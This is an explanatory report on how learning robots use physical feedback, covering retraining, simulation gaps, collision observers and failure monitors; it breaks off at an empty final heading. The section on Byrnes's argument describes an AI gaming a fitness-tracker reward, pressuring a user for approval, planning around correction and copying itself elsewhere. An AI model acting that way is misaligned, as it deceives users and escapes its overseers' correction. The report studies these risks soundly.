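# Physical feedback and safety in robots that learn: detecting errors, correcting controllers and the hazards in factories

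## How a learning robot uses the results of its actions

A learning robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into movement, comes at least partly from training on examples or by trial and error. In an ordinary industrial robot, an engineer writes out each motion. Physical feedback is whatever the robot can measure after it has acted, including the force on its wrist, the position its arm actually reached, the view from its cameras and, in a factory, whether the finished part passes inspection. Engineers use this information to stop a robot, let it try again, or train a better controller. Only training changes the controller itself, which matters when judging whether the robot is safe.

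### Fixed programs and learned controllers

Most industrial robots do not learn. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe the usual way of setting one up, which the trade calls "teaching". An engineer enters a list of waypoints, which are positions and orientations for the robot's hand, together with simple actions such as closing the gripper or switching on a tool. The robot then replays the list. This works very well as long as every part sits in the same place, so fixtures hold the parts there. According to Sung, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Industry*, a change of product may require reprogramming, recalibration, re-teaching and sometimes a rebuilt workcell.

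Researchers call a learned controller a policy. It is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes in the latest observation and outputs an action, such as "move the hand 2 mm to the left and turn it half a degree". The action it outputs for a given observation depends on its parameters, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. The robot may move differently as its observations change, but the policy changes only when its parameters do.

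There are two main ways to set the parameters. In imitation learning, people steer the robot through the task, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match theirs. Kim and colleagues at the Korean robot maker Neuromeka began with 180 demonstrations of inserting a cable, a little over 19 minutes of recording. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Much of this trial and error can take place in simulation, where a jammed part does no damage.

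A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot motion. Its developers first train it on images and text and on data from many robots and tasks, so that a user might one day assign new work by asking for it. Results on factory work have so far been poor. Sung and colleagues tested five general-purpose policies, including VLAs, on simulated tasks of moving parts to and from conveyor belts, and each policy failed all 360 of its attempts. All five had been trained on household tasks, so this result shows only that such skill does not carry over to a conveyor, not that a VLA could never learn to work at one. Kim and colleagues did train a VLA on their own factory data, but it still succeeded less often at cable insertion than either a conventional hand-designed controller or their smaller, specialised policy.

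### A peg and a tight hole

A robot arm may have to push a peg or the end of a cable into a hole that is only slightly wider. Cameras on the arm's wrist film the hole, and a sensor in the wrist measures the wrench, meaning the three forces and three torques acting there. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) uses this arrangement with two cameras, a peg 16 mm across and a gap of about 0.1 mm around it. The policy issues a small correction 15 times a second. Neuromeka's version has a gap of 0.3 to 0.6 mm between a cable tip and a hole in a circuit board, and a load cell (a type of force gauge) under the workpiece.

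A robot cannot always tell from cameras alone whether an action has worked. If its estimate of a hole's position is slightly off, the peg lands on the rim, and pushing down further raises the force without moving the peg in. Kim and colleagues found it hard to tell a stuck cable from a moving one in their images because the resolution was too low, but the load cell detected when the cable was stuck.

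One attempt from start to finish is an episode. In the connector-insertion experiments that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Leverage Compliance*, an episode ends when the connector is home or after 150 decisions by the policy, which at ten decisions a second makes 15 seconds. For reinforcement learning, each step t of the episode earns a reward r_t, a number meant to stand for a good outcome. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode of T steps:

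R = r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + … + r_(T−1)

Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average return. The return is often a discounted sum, in which each reward r_t is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that early success counts for more than late success.

Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 when an image classifier judges the connector fully inserted, and subtract 0.01 at every step. Ignoring discounting and a further deduction for wasteful pushing, an insertion that takes 60 steps has a return of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, one that takes 30 steps has 0.70, and an attempt that runs out of time has −1.50. These returns rank the attempts sensibly, but they don't show which of the 60 movements helped and which wasted time. Working that out is much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning.

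### Within milliseconds

Suppose now that the peg touches the rim. The policy in the connector experiments decides on a new movement every tenth of a second, which is slow by the standards of a hard collision. Underneath it, therefore, runs a second controller that reads the wrench 100 times a second and adds a correction to whatever the policy has commanded. For a single direction of motion its rule is roughly

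M · du/dt + D · u = F

where F is the measured force (with very small readings set to zero), u is the correction, expressed as a velocity, and M and D are a virtual mass and a virtual damping that engineers choose in advance. Under a steady force the correction settles at u = F/D. The arm thus behaves like a heavy object in thick oil: push against it and it drifts away, faster the harder the push. It begins to give way within about a hundredth of a second, before the policy has made its next decision. Engineers know the technique as admittance control. The low-level loops of current robots typically run at 50 to 1,000 cycles a second, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by Lan, Li and colleagues at Grid Robotics.

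The robot can stop on the same timescale. A rule can halt the arm as soon as the force passes a limit, without first identifying the cause.

Neither the yielding nor the stop involves any learning, and M and D do not change even after a thousand insertions. Force feedback also works without a learned policy above it. *Delta6* (2026) presents a low-cost force-sensing gripper mount. With it, an ordinary motion planner lowers the peg until the mount detects light contact, moves the peg outward in a spiral, and treats a sudden drop in force as the sign that the peg has reached the hole. Some conventional robots therefore use feedback from their actions, though many use almost none.

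### Within an episode

Sometimes giving way does not free the cable. When Neuromeka's load cell registers too much force, the robot pulls the cable back 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again. The distance is random so that the next try does not start in exactly the same place. This rule is part of the program around the policy, and the policy itself does not change between tries.

A policy that responds to force can seem to be learning even when its parameters are fixed. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that receives the force on the robot's fingertips as one of its inputs. If the peg lands on the rim, the force changes, and the policy shifts the peg about until it slips in. An onlooker would probably say that the robot is learning where the hole is, which is fair in everyday speech, but its actions change only because its inputs do. All the training took place in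 simulation, on a hexagonal peg. The parameters then stayed fixed throughout the tests on the real robot, where this one policy succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight tasks that were not in its training.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey *Physical AI*. During execution, new observations can change the robot's estimate of its situation and therefore its next action, but the parameters stay the same. This is also true of newer systems in which a general-purpose AI model directs the policies. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a grasping skill that reports success although the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The model then checks the scene from another side and picks a different grasp. Such a decision can take from several seconds to tens of seconds, so it can rescue a failed attempt but is far too slow to soften a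 collision.

### Across episodes

The results of a robot's actions alter its policy through retraining. After training their first cable-insertion policy, Kim and colleagues ran it, let it fail, and had people demonstrate the correction starting from the failed state. They then added these recordings to the training data. They added only five episodes for cable insertion, totaling 16 seconds, and 14 episodes for soldering. Retraining produces a policy with new parameters, which apply to every later cable, including those the old policy would have handled well.

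Developers usually collect data, train a policy and then deploy it, with days or weeks between versions. Some groups have shortened this gap drastically. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, kept a fleet of 16 two-armed robots at work on jobs such as restocking groceries and making tea, while a central computer updated one shared VLA from their attempts and sent the new version back to them. Updates come even faster in the connector experiments, where the computer adjusts the policy during an attempt, using stored data from earlier steps. A robot is learning if its parameters change, however long the updates take.

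A robot can also use the same force reading at two speeds. The fast controller uses it to move the arm at the moment of contact, and the reading later becomes training data that changes the policy. In the connector experiments, the policy sometimes kept pushing while the fast controller was yielding, and the two commands partly cancelled while the load on the connector stayed high. *Learning to Leverage Compliance* addresses this by recording the fast readings and reducing the reward whenever the policy and controller work against each other. On successful insertions, peak forces were about 30% lower and peak torques about 64% lower than with the comparison method.

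Gao and colleagues treat validation, release and activation as separate steps, so a factory can wait until a retrained policy has passed its tests before running it on a robot.

A robot with memory can change its behaviour from one episode to the next without any change to its parameters. For example, it can store a note that the holes in this batch sit slightly to the left and feed that note to its controller the next day. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, learned manipulation skills on a real arm by tracing each failure to the step where it began, without demonstrations or updates to the model. What it learned must be stored outside the parameters, presumably in notes or code. If a factory freezes the policy but lets the robot keep updating its memory, the robot's behaviour can still change.

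### What "learning on the factory floor" can mean

Public accounts often fail to distinguish between a robot that responds to sensor readings and one that changes its policy. In November 2025 the Chinese company AgiBot announced that it had deployed reinforcement learning on a pilot production line with Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) reports the company's claim that its robots learn and adapt directly on the factory floor and acquire a new skill within tens of minutes. AgiBot lists several advantages, including compensation for small shifts in the position of parts and fast retraining when the product changes. Retraining changes the policy, but the compensation may need only a fixed policy that responds to sensor readings, as in the peg experiments of Ma and colleagues.

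According to Ubergizmo (2025), the trained robot on the Longcheer line runs on its own and retrains only when the environment or the product changes. If that is right, its policy is as fixed on an ordinary day as a list of waypoints, though far more responsive. An inspector who tests the policy on Friday can expect the same one to be running on Monday. If a policy updates continually, the test covers only the version that was running at the time.

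### How many robots learn on the job

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that a record five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones during the year. The federation does not break the total down by type of controller, but its position paper on AI in robotics describes reinforcement learning as "still emerging in industrial settings", even though the industry it represents has an incentive to sound advanced.

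No one seems to have published a count of robots that retrain from their own work. The examples are scattered experiments and pilots. Neuromeka's factory trial used one workstation with two arms. The fleet in *Learning while Deploying* had 16 robots, none of which did factory work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports shared learning across as many as 96 robots, about one for every 52,000 in the federation's total.

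Companies surely do more than they publish. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the humanoid maker Apptronik gathers data at the sites of customers, including Mercedes-Benz, and that data helps train Google's Gemini Robotics models. The robots at those sites therefore contribute to later policies, though very indirectly. But even 5,000 such robots would be only 0.1% of the robots now working in factories.

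## How correcting a robot differs from correcting a purely digital system

A robot gets far less practice than a program does, and its sensors capture less of the result of each attempt. Google DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more during its reinforcement learning, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. At 30 seconds an attempt, one robot would need about 95 years to try inserting a cable a hundred million times.

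The table compares a robot with a mathematics agent, such as AlphaProof, or with a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs).

| | Coding or mathematics agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error signal | Compiler, test suite or proof checker | Force, position and camera readings; later inspection of the part |
| Completeness | Exact view of the output, but only for the requirements someone wrote down | Every physical effect is real, but sensors register only some of them |
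| Speed | Usually seconds to minutes, while the task waits | Milliseconds for a collision, months for some defects |
| Cost of a trial | Computing | Computing, robot time, parts, wear and often a person's time |
| Undoing an action | Restore a saved copy | Possible for some movements; a bent pin stays bent |
| Parallel trials | Thousands of identical copies | One machine per trial, each slightly different |
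| Change between trials | Same software and files every time, if developers wish | Gears wear, motors warm up, parts vary |

Digital mistakes are usually easier to reverse than physical ones, but there are exceptions. A coding agent that sends a payment or deletes the only copy of a file may be unable to undo the action. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, treats live interactions as irreversible for this reason. By contrast, a robot that puts a block down in the wrong place can usually pick it up again.

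### Ten thousand attempts

Ten thousand attempts at 30 seconds each would take one robot about three and a half days without a break, not counting resets, when someone or something has to pull the part out and put it back at the start. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports times for tests on a real arm with resets included. Fifty attempts at fitting a gear took about 15 minutes, or 18 seconds each, but 48 attempts at screwing a nut onto a bolt took 83 minutes, or 104 seconds each. Ten thousand attempts with the nut would take 12 days at that pace.

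A hundred robots working in parallel would cut the 83 hours to 50 minutes, but someone has to buy, calibrate and maintain them.

One experiment nearly isolates what the physical world adds. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari video games by moving a real joystick, using a camera to see the screen. Researchers have long used the same games as a purely digital test, in which the game usually waits for the next action. With the robot, the game keeps running, and the joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after an image appears, not counting the time a neural network takes to choose the move. Learning six games, with four or five runs of each, took around 145 hours. The equipment costs less than $1,000, so the main constraint was time.

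The equipment also kept changing while they developed it. Screws worked loose, the plastic gears inside the motors wore out, and a plastic connecting piece broke. Then the joystick wore out, which surprised them because people use the same model for long periods without trouble. They traced this to jerky movements caused by the motors' default settings. They solved these problems with thread-locking glue, metal parts, gentler settings and a rule that briefly cuts a motor's torque when its current spikes. The robots then ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. Even so, small differences between the conditions a policy learned in and those it later ran in could significantly lower its performance. Software developers have a similar problem when a library their program uses changes, but they can reinstall the old version, which isn't possible with a worn gear.

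### Physics as a judge

A peg that is too wide will not go into its hole, whatever the robot's policy outputs. Software tests are easier to satisfy wrongly, because they check only what the person writing them thought of. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops language models, says that tests take few resources to run and are easy to scale but cover only a thin layer of what the user wants. A correct program can also fail, for example because the test requires a spelling mistake in the output. Adding tests helps only up to a point. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses extra hidden tests, but even these cannot certify that a program meets its whole specification. Physical parts, by contrast, are subject to requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, two metals may expand differently in the heat even if the engineer forgot to allow for it.

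When a program fails a test, a developer can usually run it again with identical inputs and stop it at any line. A robot, however, can detect the outcome of its actions only through its sensors. Gao and colleagues explain that an image can show an object's shape but leave uncertain its mass, its friction and whether anything is touching it. A closed gripper may be holding nothing. If a robot misses a cup, its estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, its grip unsuitable or its movement too late, and the miss looks much the same in all three cases.

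*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and concluded that the physical world lacks the easily applied, well-defined criteria of mathematics and code. Success is often a matter of degree. For example, a robot may insert a peg fully but scratch it badly. The judgement may also have to come before the task ends, because one wrong movement can damage the hardware, whereas a coding agent can finish its work, run the tests and discard the result if they fail.

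A digital test suite can therefore be a more complete check than physical feedback, even though physical feedback is stricter. A proof checker is the most complete, since it examines every step and leaves open only whether the formal statement expresses the intended question. How complete a robot's feedback is depends on the task. A good depth measurement is nearly enough to confirm that a peg is in its hole, but no sensor on the arm can determine how long a soldered connection will last. *RLVP* finds that software environments detect mistakes more reliably than they certify progress, and the same seems true of robots. A sudden rise in force is good evidence of trouble, but a low force does not prove that a cable is inserted.

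### Consequences that arrive late or never

A jam has an immediate consequence. The force rises within the same episode, and training can connect it with the movements just before.

Wear appears late and results from thousands of movements. The return covers a single episode, so it does not include a gearbox failure the following week. Counting later episodes would not help much, because discounting shrinks distant penalties almost to nothing. At ten decisions a second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty one minute away keeps 0.99^600, or about 0.24%, of its weight. Even with γ = 0.999, a penalty an hour away keeps only about 2 × 10^−16. Engineers can instead penalise rough motion as it happens. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, the reward for a successful assembly is 100, with small deductions for large commands, abrupt changes and fast joints, which discourage violent movement but do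 not measure wear.

A robot cannot observe some consequences of its actions. For example, a solder joint may pass inspection and then crack six months later in a customer's device. The robot receives no signal unless someone traces the returned device to the episode in which the joint was made, and by then the policy may have changed several times. Until then, the faulty joint is recorded in the training data as a success.

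Software can also hide faults for years, but when someone finds a security hole, developers can reproduce it from the stored code and send a correction to every copy. Even if a manufacturer could retrain its soldering robot just as quickly, it would still have to recall the devices the robot had already soldered.

### Practice in simulation

Developers use simulation to make practice for robots quicker and less expensive, closer to what it is for software. A simulator computes how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move. It can run many copies at once and reset everything without physical work.

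Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a company account, describes teaching a humanoid robot to walk this way. Figure simulated thousands of robots in parallel and gathered years of walking data in a few hours. For example, 4,000 virtual robots moving no faster than real ones would collect 16,000 hours of practice in four hours, which is nearly two years. *A Balanced Data Diet* simulated up to just over a million copies of an arm learning to screw on a nut. Each copy made 25 decisions a second, so one decision by every copy adds up to almost 12 hours of practice. Training ran for 7,500 rounds and took 128 hours on at least 64 graphics processors. Even with only one decision per copy in each round, that would be about ten years of practice.

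No simulator matches the real machine exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. The standard remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of a simulated episode, the computer draws a set of physical properties ξ, such as the mass of a part, the friction and the delay in the motors, from ranges that engineers have chosen. Training then raises the average return over all the draws:

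J = E_ξ[R(ξ)]

Here R(ξ) is the return in a simulator with properties ξ, and E_ξ is the average over ξ. A policy that works at every friction value from 0.4 to 1.0 should work on a real surface whose friction nobody measured, as long as the true value is in that range. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes how OpenAI extended this method in 2019 by widening the ranges as the policy improved, and got a robot hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

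Figure varied the virtual robots' bodies, the ground they walked on and the shoves they received. On the real robot, it added a controller that corrects the motor torques about a thousand times a second. Ten robots then walked using the same network, without individual tuning. The company gives no rate of falls, and it acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation "is guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots".

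### What simulation leaves out

Domain randomisation varies the numbers in a simulator's equations but does not change the equations themselves. If the equations treat every object as perfectly rigid, no friction value will make a cable bend. The survey *World Models* (2026) raises this objection to using randomisation to correct for wrong physics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes experiments on four-legged robots in which varying the dynamics was not enough, and the researchers first had to build a better model of the motors.

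The gap between simulation and reality shows most clearly in tasks that involve contact. In simulation, the camera-based policies in *A Balanced Data Diet* succeeded at 96% of gear insertions, 93% of rod insertions and 89% of nut-and-bolt assemblies. On a real arm, they succeeded at 94%, 61% and 37.5%. Each real-arm figure comes from only about 50 attempts and could easily be off by ten points, but that would not explain the drops in rod insertion and nut-and-bolt assembly.

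The researchers identified the simulated friction of the gripper's pads as one cause. An earlier project had set the coefficient to 100, so high that almost any grip held, including physically implausible ones. They wanted a lower value, but training was not stable at 0.5, 1 or 1.5, so they settled on 2. The simulator was unrealistic partly because realistic friction made the task too hard to learn. They also covered the real workspace's polished board with tape because it was slippery and the robot could see its own reflection in it.

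According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), engineers can often correct errors in a robot's simulated geometry, but friction, play in the gears, contact and deformation are harder to get right. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adds wear, heat and ageing batteries to the effects that simulators usually omit or simplify. These omissions matter more the longer a robot works, because a policy that passes every test when first installed may perform worse as the robot's hardware changes.

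People are even harder to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans usually follow preset movements with a few basic reactions, and that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave. It might learn, for example, that a worker always steps aside. A collision in the simulator hurts nobody, and it doesn't reduce the policy's reward unless someone has written a penalty for it.

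Training in simulation can also use rewards based on exact collisions and positions, which a real robot cannot measure. This information is no longer available once the policy runs in the factory.

### The argument that experience makes learning safer

Reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton expect future AI agents in general, including health assistants and scientific tools, to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They accept that this will increase some risks, because agents that pursue long-term goals by themselves give people fewer chances to intervene and may be harder to interpret. But they also see safety benefits in learning from experience, and physical robots are a good place to test for those benefits.

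One benefit of learning is adaptation. A fixed system can become unsuited to a changed world, they argue, whereas an agent that learns "could observe and learn to circumvent malfunctioning hardware". *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) provides some experimental support. It adds a network that uses recent commands and observations to estimate how much strength each joint has left, so that the policy can shift work to healthier joints. In simulation, this raised success on manipulation tasks by up to 15.2 percentage points over a policy trained for healthy joints. However, each simulated fault simply scaled down the effect of a command, so the result may not apply to faults such as a seized bearing or a faulty sensor.

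Working around a fault is not always safe. A robot that compensates for a weakening joint may keep production going but hide the symptom that would have alerted a technician. On the Atari robot, which Sutton helped to develop, people found the worn parts and replaced them.

Silver and Sutton also argue that people can correct a bad reward after seeing its effects. In their proposal, a neural network combines measured signals into a reward, and the user's feedback adjusts the network. For a user who wants to get fitter, the signals could be heart rate, sleep and steps. They write that misaligned rewards can often be "incrementally corrected over time by trial and error", though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

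Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that learning from experience does not give an agent the right goal. Experience can show an agent what happens when it acts, but someone still has to decide what counts as good, and a measurement is only a stand-in for that. An AI rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's approval, the AI could pressure the user into approving. Byrnes argues that adjusting the mixture of reward signals does not help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous.

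He agrees that trial and error works for now. Developers train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. *A Balanced Data Diet* describes a policy that kept dropping the nut onto the bolt and flipping it over instead of screwing it on. The researchers suspected the reward, which required one particular side of the nut to face up even though both sides were the same. They removed that condition and adjusted the size of the robot's movements, and the policy then completed the task.

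Byrnes expects this method to fail once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it. He adds that for some actions, such as an AI copying itself to another computer, an update afterwards comes too late. Experiments with nuts and cables can't show what far more capable systems would do, but they do show that correction by trial and error already has a more ordinary weakness on robots. It works only if someone notices the bad result and traces it to the reward, and if the damage is tolerable. The flipped nut was visible, harmless and easy to repeat. The joystick's wear showed up only after extended use, and the game score didn't measure it. The cracked solder joint might never be traced to the reward. Silver and Sutton's position is well supported for mistakes like the flipped nut, but those do the least damage.

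Their remaining point is that physical trials take time and so "may provide a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement". The 83 hours support this for practice on real machines. But the limit doesn't slow a system like AlphaProof, and simulation removes much of it for skills such as walking. It holds best for contact, wear and behaviour around people, which simulators handle badly.

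That is only partly reassuring, because when robots gain experience slowly, their mistakes take longer to discover, just as their abilities take longer to develop. A robot may work for months before anyone finds out that its policy is ruining a gearbox. Copying the policy is quick, so by then a company could have installed it on a thousand robots.

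## Detecting that something is going wrong during an action

A robot can detect some of its mistakes while it is still moving. It can detect a collision from forces within milliseconds, but a missed grasp may produce no unusual force, and a camera-based program may take several seconds to detect it. Both methods calculate a number that tends to rise when something is wrong, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Setting the threshold too low makes the robot stop repeatedly for no reason, while setting it too high causes it to miss real problems.

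### Sensing contact

A force sensor in a robot's wrist does not detect the elbow hitting a shelf. Touch sensors can detect very light contact, but only where they are installed. To detect a collision anywhere along the arm, engineers use the torque at each joint, because a push on the arm usually loads the joints between the point of contact and the base.

Some arms have a torque sensor in every joint. On others, the computer estimates the torque from the motor's current, which is roughly proportional to it. This needs no extra hardware, but friction in the gearbox between the motor and the arm uses up some of the torque.

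The motors also need torque to hold the arm up and to accelerate it, even when it touches nothing. The standard way to separate out the effect of contact is the generalised momentum observer, which Alessandro De Luca and colleagues developed in the 2000s. It compares the arm's measured momentum with the momentum that a model predicts, and treats the difference as the result of an outside force. The model is the arm's equation of motion:

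M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇)·q̇ + g(q) + f = τ + τ_ext

- q is the list of joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their velocities and accelerations.
- M(q) is the arm's inertia in its current position (not the virtual mass of the admittance controller).
- C(q, q̇)·q̇ is the torque from centrifugal and Coriolis effects, by which moving one joint loads another.
- g(q) is the torque from gravity, and f is the torque lost to friction.
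- τ is the torque from the motors, and τ_ext is the torque from outside contact.

An engineer could solve this equation for τ_ext directly, but that requires the accelerations. Most robots measure only joint angles, and calculating accelerations from them greatly amplifies the noise. The momentum p = M(q)·q̇ requires only velocities. Its rate of change follows from the equation of motion and the identity dM/dt = C + Cᵀ, which holds when C is written in the usual way:

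dp/dt = τ + Cᵀ·q̇ − g − f + τ_ext

The computer can measure or model everything on the right except τ_ext. It therefore adds up the known terms over time and compares the total with the measured momentum:

r(t) = K · [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + Cᵀ·q̇ − g − f + r) ds ]

Here r, the residual, has one value for each joint, and K is a gain that engineers choose. Differentiating this and substituting the previous equation gives

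dr/dt = K · (τ_ext − r)

The residual therefore follows the external torque with a delay of about 1/K. If a constant contact torque τ_ext suddenly appears, the residual is r(t) = τ_ext·(1 − e^(−Kt)). With K = 50 per second and a threshold of 5 newton-metres (N·m), a contact of 20 N·m triggers the alarm after about 6 milliseconds, and one of 6 N·m triggers it after about 36 milliseconds. A contact of 4 N·m never triggers it. A higher K shortens the delay but lets more noise through.

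Errors in the model limit how low the threshold can be, because they appear in the residual just as a contact would. Suppose the arm holds a part 0.8 m from the shoulder, and the model's value for the part's mass is off by 0.5 kg. That alone produces a torque error of 0.5 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 3.9 N·m. If the friction estimate is off by another 2 N·m, the residual can reach 5.9 N·m with nothing touching the arm, so the threshold has to be higher than that. A push on the hand goes undetected until it exceeds about 7 newtons, or about 15 if the errors act against it.

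Friction is the harder of these errors to remove, because it changes with speed, load, temperature and wear. An observer tuned on a warm robot may raise false alarms when the robot is cold. A torque sensor on the arm's side of the gearbox avoids most of this problem.

The observer does not depend on the policy, so it still works after the policy is retrained, but it cannot distinguish accidental contact from intended contact. A robot inserting a peg has to push, so engineers must allow higher forces during insertion, which is also when jams occur.

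### Monitors for learned policies

A force limit cannot detect that a robot has frozen halfway through a task or is carrying an empty gripper to the box. To detect such failures, researchers use a failure monitor, a program that computes a failure score at each step of a running episode. Most of these monitors use camera images and the robot's position, not forces.

*SAFE* (2025) monitors a VLA for signs of failure by using a small network to classify the VLA's internal activations, a technique adapted from one for detecting false statements by language models. The network learns from episodes that people have labelled as successes or failures, and it adds less than a millisecond to each decision. Language models can also be checked by generating several answers and seeing whether they agree, but this is less practical on a moving robot because generating ten candidate actions instead of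 one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

The researchers tested *SAFE* on a real arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. Each task had 30 successful and 30 failed episodes, and three tasks at a time were left out of the monitor's training. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. *SAFE* reached 0.87 on the tasks it had trained on but 0.64 on the tasks left out, which is a serious weakness for a monitor meant for general-purpose policies.

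On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the monitor flagged 40% of one policy's failures after the first step, with the false alarm rate set at 15%. Nothing could have gone wrong by then, so the monitor must have been responding to the task or the starting position. Such a warning predicts an error rather than detecting one, but it could still be useful, since the robot could decline to start.

A monitor can also learn from successes alone. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance. One of their policies, trying to put a square nut on a peg, dropped the nut early, dropped it late, failed to pick it up or left it tilted in several different ways. Their system, FAIL-Detect, measures how unusual the current situation is. In its best version, a network learns to convert observations from successful demonstrations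 into random noise centred on zero. It tends to convert unfamiliar observations into values far from zero, and the squared distance from zero is the failure score. Each check takes about 40 milliseconds.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. With the best scoring method for each setting, it was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They picked the best method after seeing the results, so a factory should expect somewhat lower accuracy. If false alarms stayed at the intended 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean catching only 57% of failures. On average, the alarms came before a successful episode would have ended.

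### Predicting ahead

The same image can mean different things at different moments. An object on the table is normal before a grasp, but after the robot has tried to lift it, it means that the grasp failed. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out a given action. A second network examines the sequence of predictions and estimates whether the episode will fail. It trains on whole episodes labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when each failure began. One check takes 184 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor, which is fast enough to run between batches of movements but too slow for reacting to a collision.

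*Foresight* had a balanced accuracy of 94% on LIBERO's longer tasks, the best of the monitors in the comparison, and an ROC-AUC of 0.89. But that benchmark makes monitors look better than they are, because the policy's success rate ranged from 2% on one task to 100% on another. Given those rates, a monitor that only identified the task and used the policy's failure rate on it as a score would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.86. Episode length can also reveal the outcome, because the simulator stops an episode as soon as it succeeds but lets a failing one run until time is up. *SAFE* corrected for this by cutting all the episodes of a task to the same length.

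BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household chores, is a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues collected equal numbers of successes and failures for each task, and the episodes average more than 8,500 steps. *Foresight* reached a balanced accuracy of 78% and an ROC-AUC of 0.76, compared with 64% and 0.72 for the best alternative.

A monitor trained on one policy can work poorly on another. Zhang and colleagues trained a monitor on a VLA called π0.5, and it worked well on a smaller policy, with an ROC-AUC of 0.94. When they trained on the smaller policy and tested on π0.5, the ROC-AUC was only 0.56. They suggest that this is because π0.5 sometimes misses an object, picks up the next one and then comes back for the first. A monitor that has never seen such a recovery may treat it as a failure. If so, retraining a policy to recover from its mistakes could make its old monitor less accurate.

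### Checking consistency and progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a system that combines two checks. One checks for erratic behaviour. Many policies plan a batch of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. The monitor samples many possible plans each time and measures how much their distribution has changed over the overlapping steps. It adds up these changes over the episode to give a score, which rises quickly if the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

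A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. The consistency check caught only 44% of a set of simulated failures that were mostly of this type. Sentinel therefore also uses a general-purpose AI model to judge whether the robot is making progress, based on video of the episode so far, a description of the task and its time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, but a robot that is merely stuck can usually wait that long.

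On a real robot that had to push a chair, the results over ten failed and ten successful episodes were:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Because the combined system was tested on so few episodes, its actual detection rate could be as low as about 70%, and its actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

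Xu and colleagues found the consistency check less effective. On their simulated nut task, it raised an alarm after 352 steps on average, while a successful episode took 151. When they replaced its fixed threshold with one that changes during the episode, the average fell to 119 steps. They left out the video check. They also had to leave the system out of their real-robot tests because it was too slow, at 1.45 seconds per step.

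These results come from different robots and tasks, so they are hard to compare. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on the same simulated tasks, none of which the monitors had trained on. Excluding *SAFE*, whose scores Tan and colleagues could not reproduce in a rerun, the monitors had ROC-AUCs of 0.58 to 0.82 over whole episodes and 0.61 to 0.69 halfway through, when a warning would be more useful. *Foresight* fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Early signs can mislead. In an example from *FIERCE*, pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket looks like progress but makes a jam more likely, while pulling back to realign it looks like a setback.

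### Setting the threshold

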